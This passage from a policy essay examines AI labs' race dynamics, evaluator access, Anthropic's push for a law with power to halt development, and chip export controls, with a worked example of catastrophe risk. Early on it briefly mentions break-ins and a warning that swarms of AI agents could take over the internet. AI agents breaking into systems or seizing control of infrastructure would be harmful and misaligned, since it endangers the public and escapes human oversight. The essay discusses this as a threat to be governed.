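The accord and the embedded evaluators could at best bring the labs to the middle case. They make cheating easier to notice, but the evaluators' access is still incomplete and nobody is required to punish a lab that cheats. Pachocki's published scores might increase trust in the same way once other labs publish comparable ones. Only Amodei's proposed power to block would reliably reduce the gain from cheating.

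The summer's break-ins made the shared downside easier to see. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The shared upside is less clear because, although all the labs would benefit from more time for alignment research, the leading lab might also give up a very valuable head start.

If one law covers all American labs, their exposure to each other is low, but that law wouldn't bind Chinese labs. Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres, so that American labs can slow down without falling behind. This conflicts with his third step, because these controls also reduce China's trust. China's state-run Global Times called his proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Trump also rejected the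 slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

### Does asking for a law concede defeat?

One could read the proposals for shared limits as an admission that Anthropic's example wasn't enough, because if the race to the top worked, rivals would already have matched the company's restraint and nobody would need a law.

Amodei was already telling the Senate in 2023 that the government should regulate AI, so Anthropic did not turn to legislation only after its example had failed. Its voluntary practices also gave lawmakers examples to draw on, roughly as Karnofsky had described. California's SB 53 requires the kind of safety framework that Anthropic pioneered, and embedded evaluators, which the November principles include, were working inside Anthropic within about a month of its first promise.

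But the argument works better for some practices than for others. Suppose each of six labs runs a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, and a new testing method would reduce it to 0.5%. If no lab adopts the method, the total risk is 11.4%. If five adopt it, the total falls to 4.4%, and a law forcing the sixth to adopt it would reduce the total to 3.0%. In this case, company example accounts for most of the reduction and the law for the rest.

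Pace is different because if five labs slow down and the sixth doesn't, the dangerous model still gets built, perhaps by the least careful lab. Each company that joined Anthropic in a long delay would also have made refusing more profitable for the next one.

Anthropic's request for a law does concede something about pace. In 2023 it promised to pause alone if it had to, and by November 2026 it was asking the government for the power to stop everyone. The concession is sensible, but it makes lobbying a much more important part of Anthropic's safety work than its founding documents suggested. The October draft was therefore a more serious failure than a clumsy letter or a careless remark. Anthropic had more influence in Washington than almost any other advocate of AI safety, and it used some of that influence to circulate a bill with weaker enforcement than one already before Congress.
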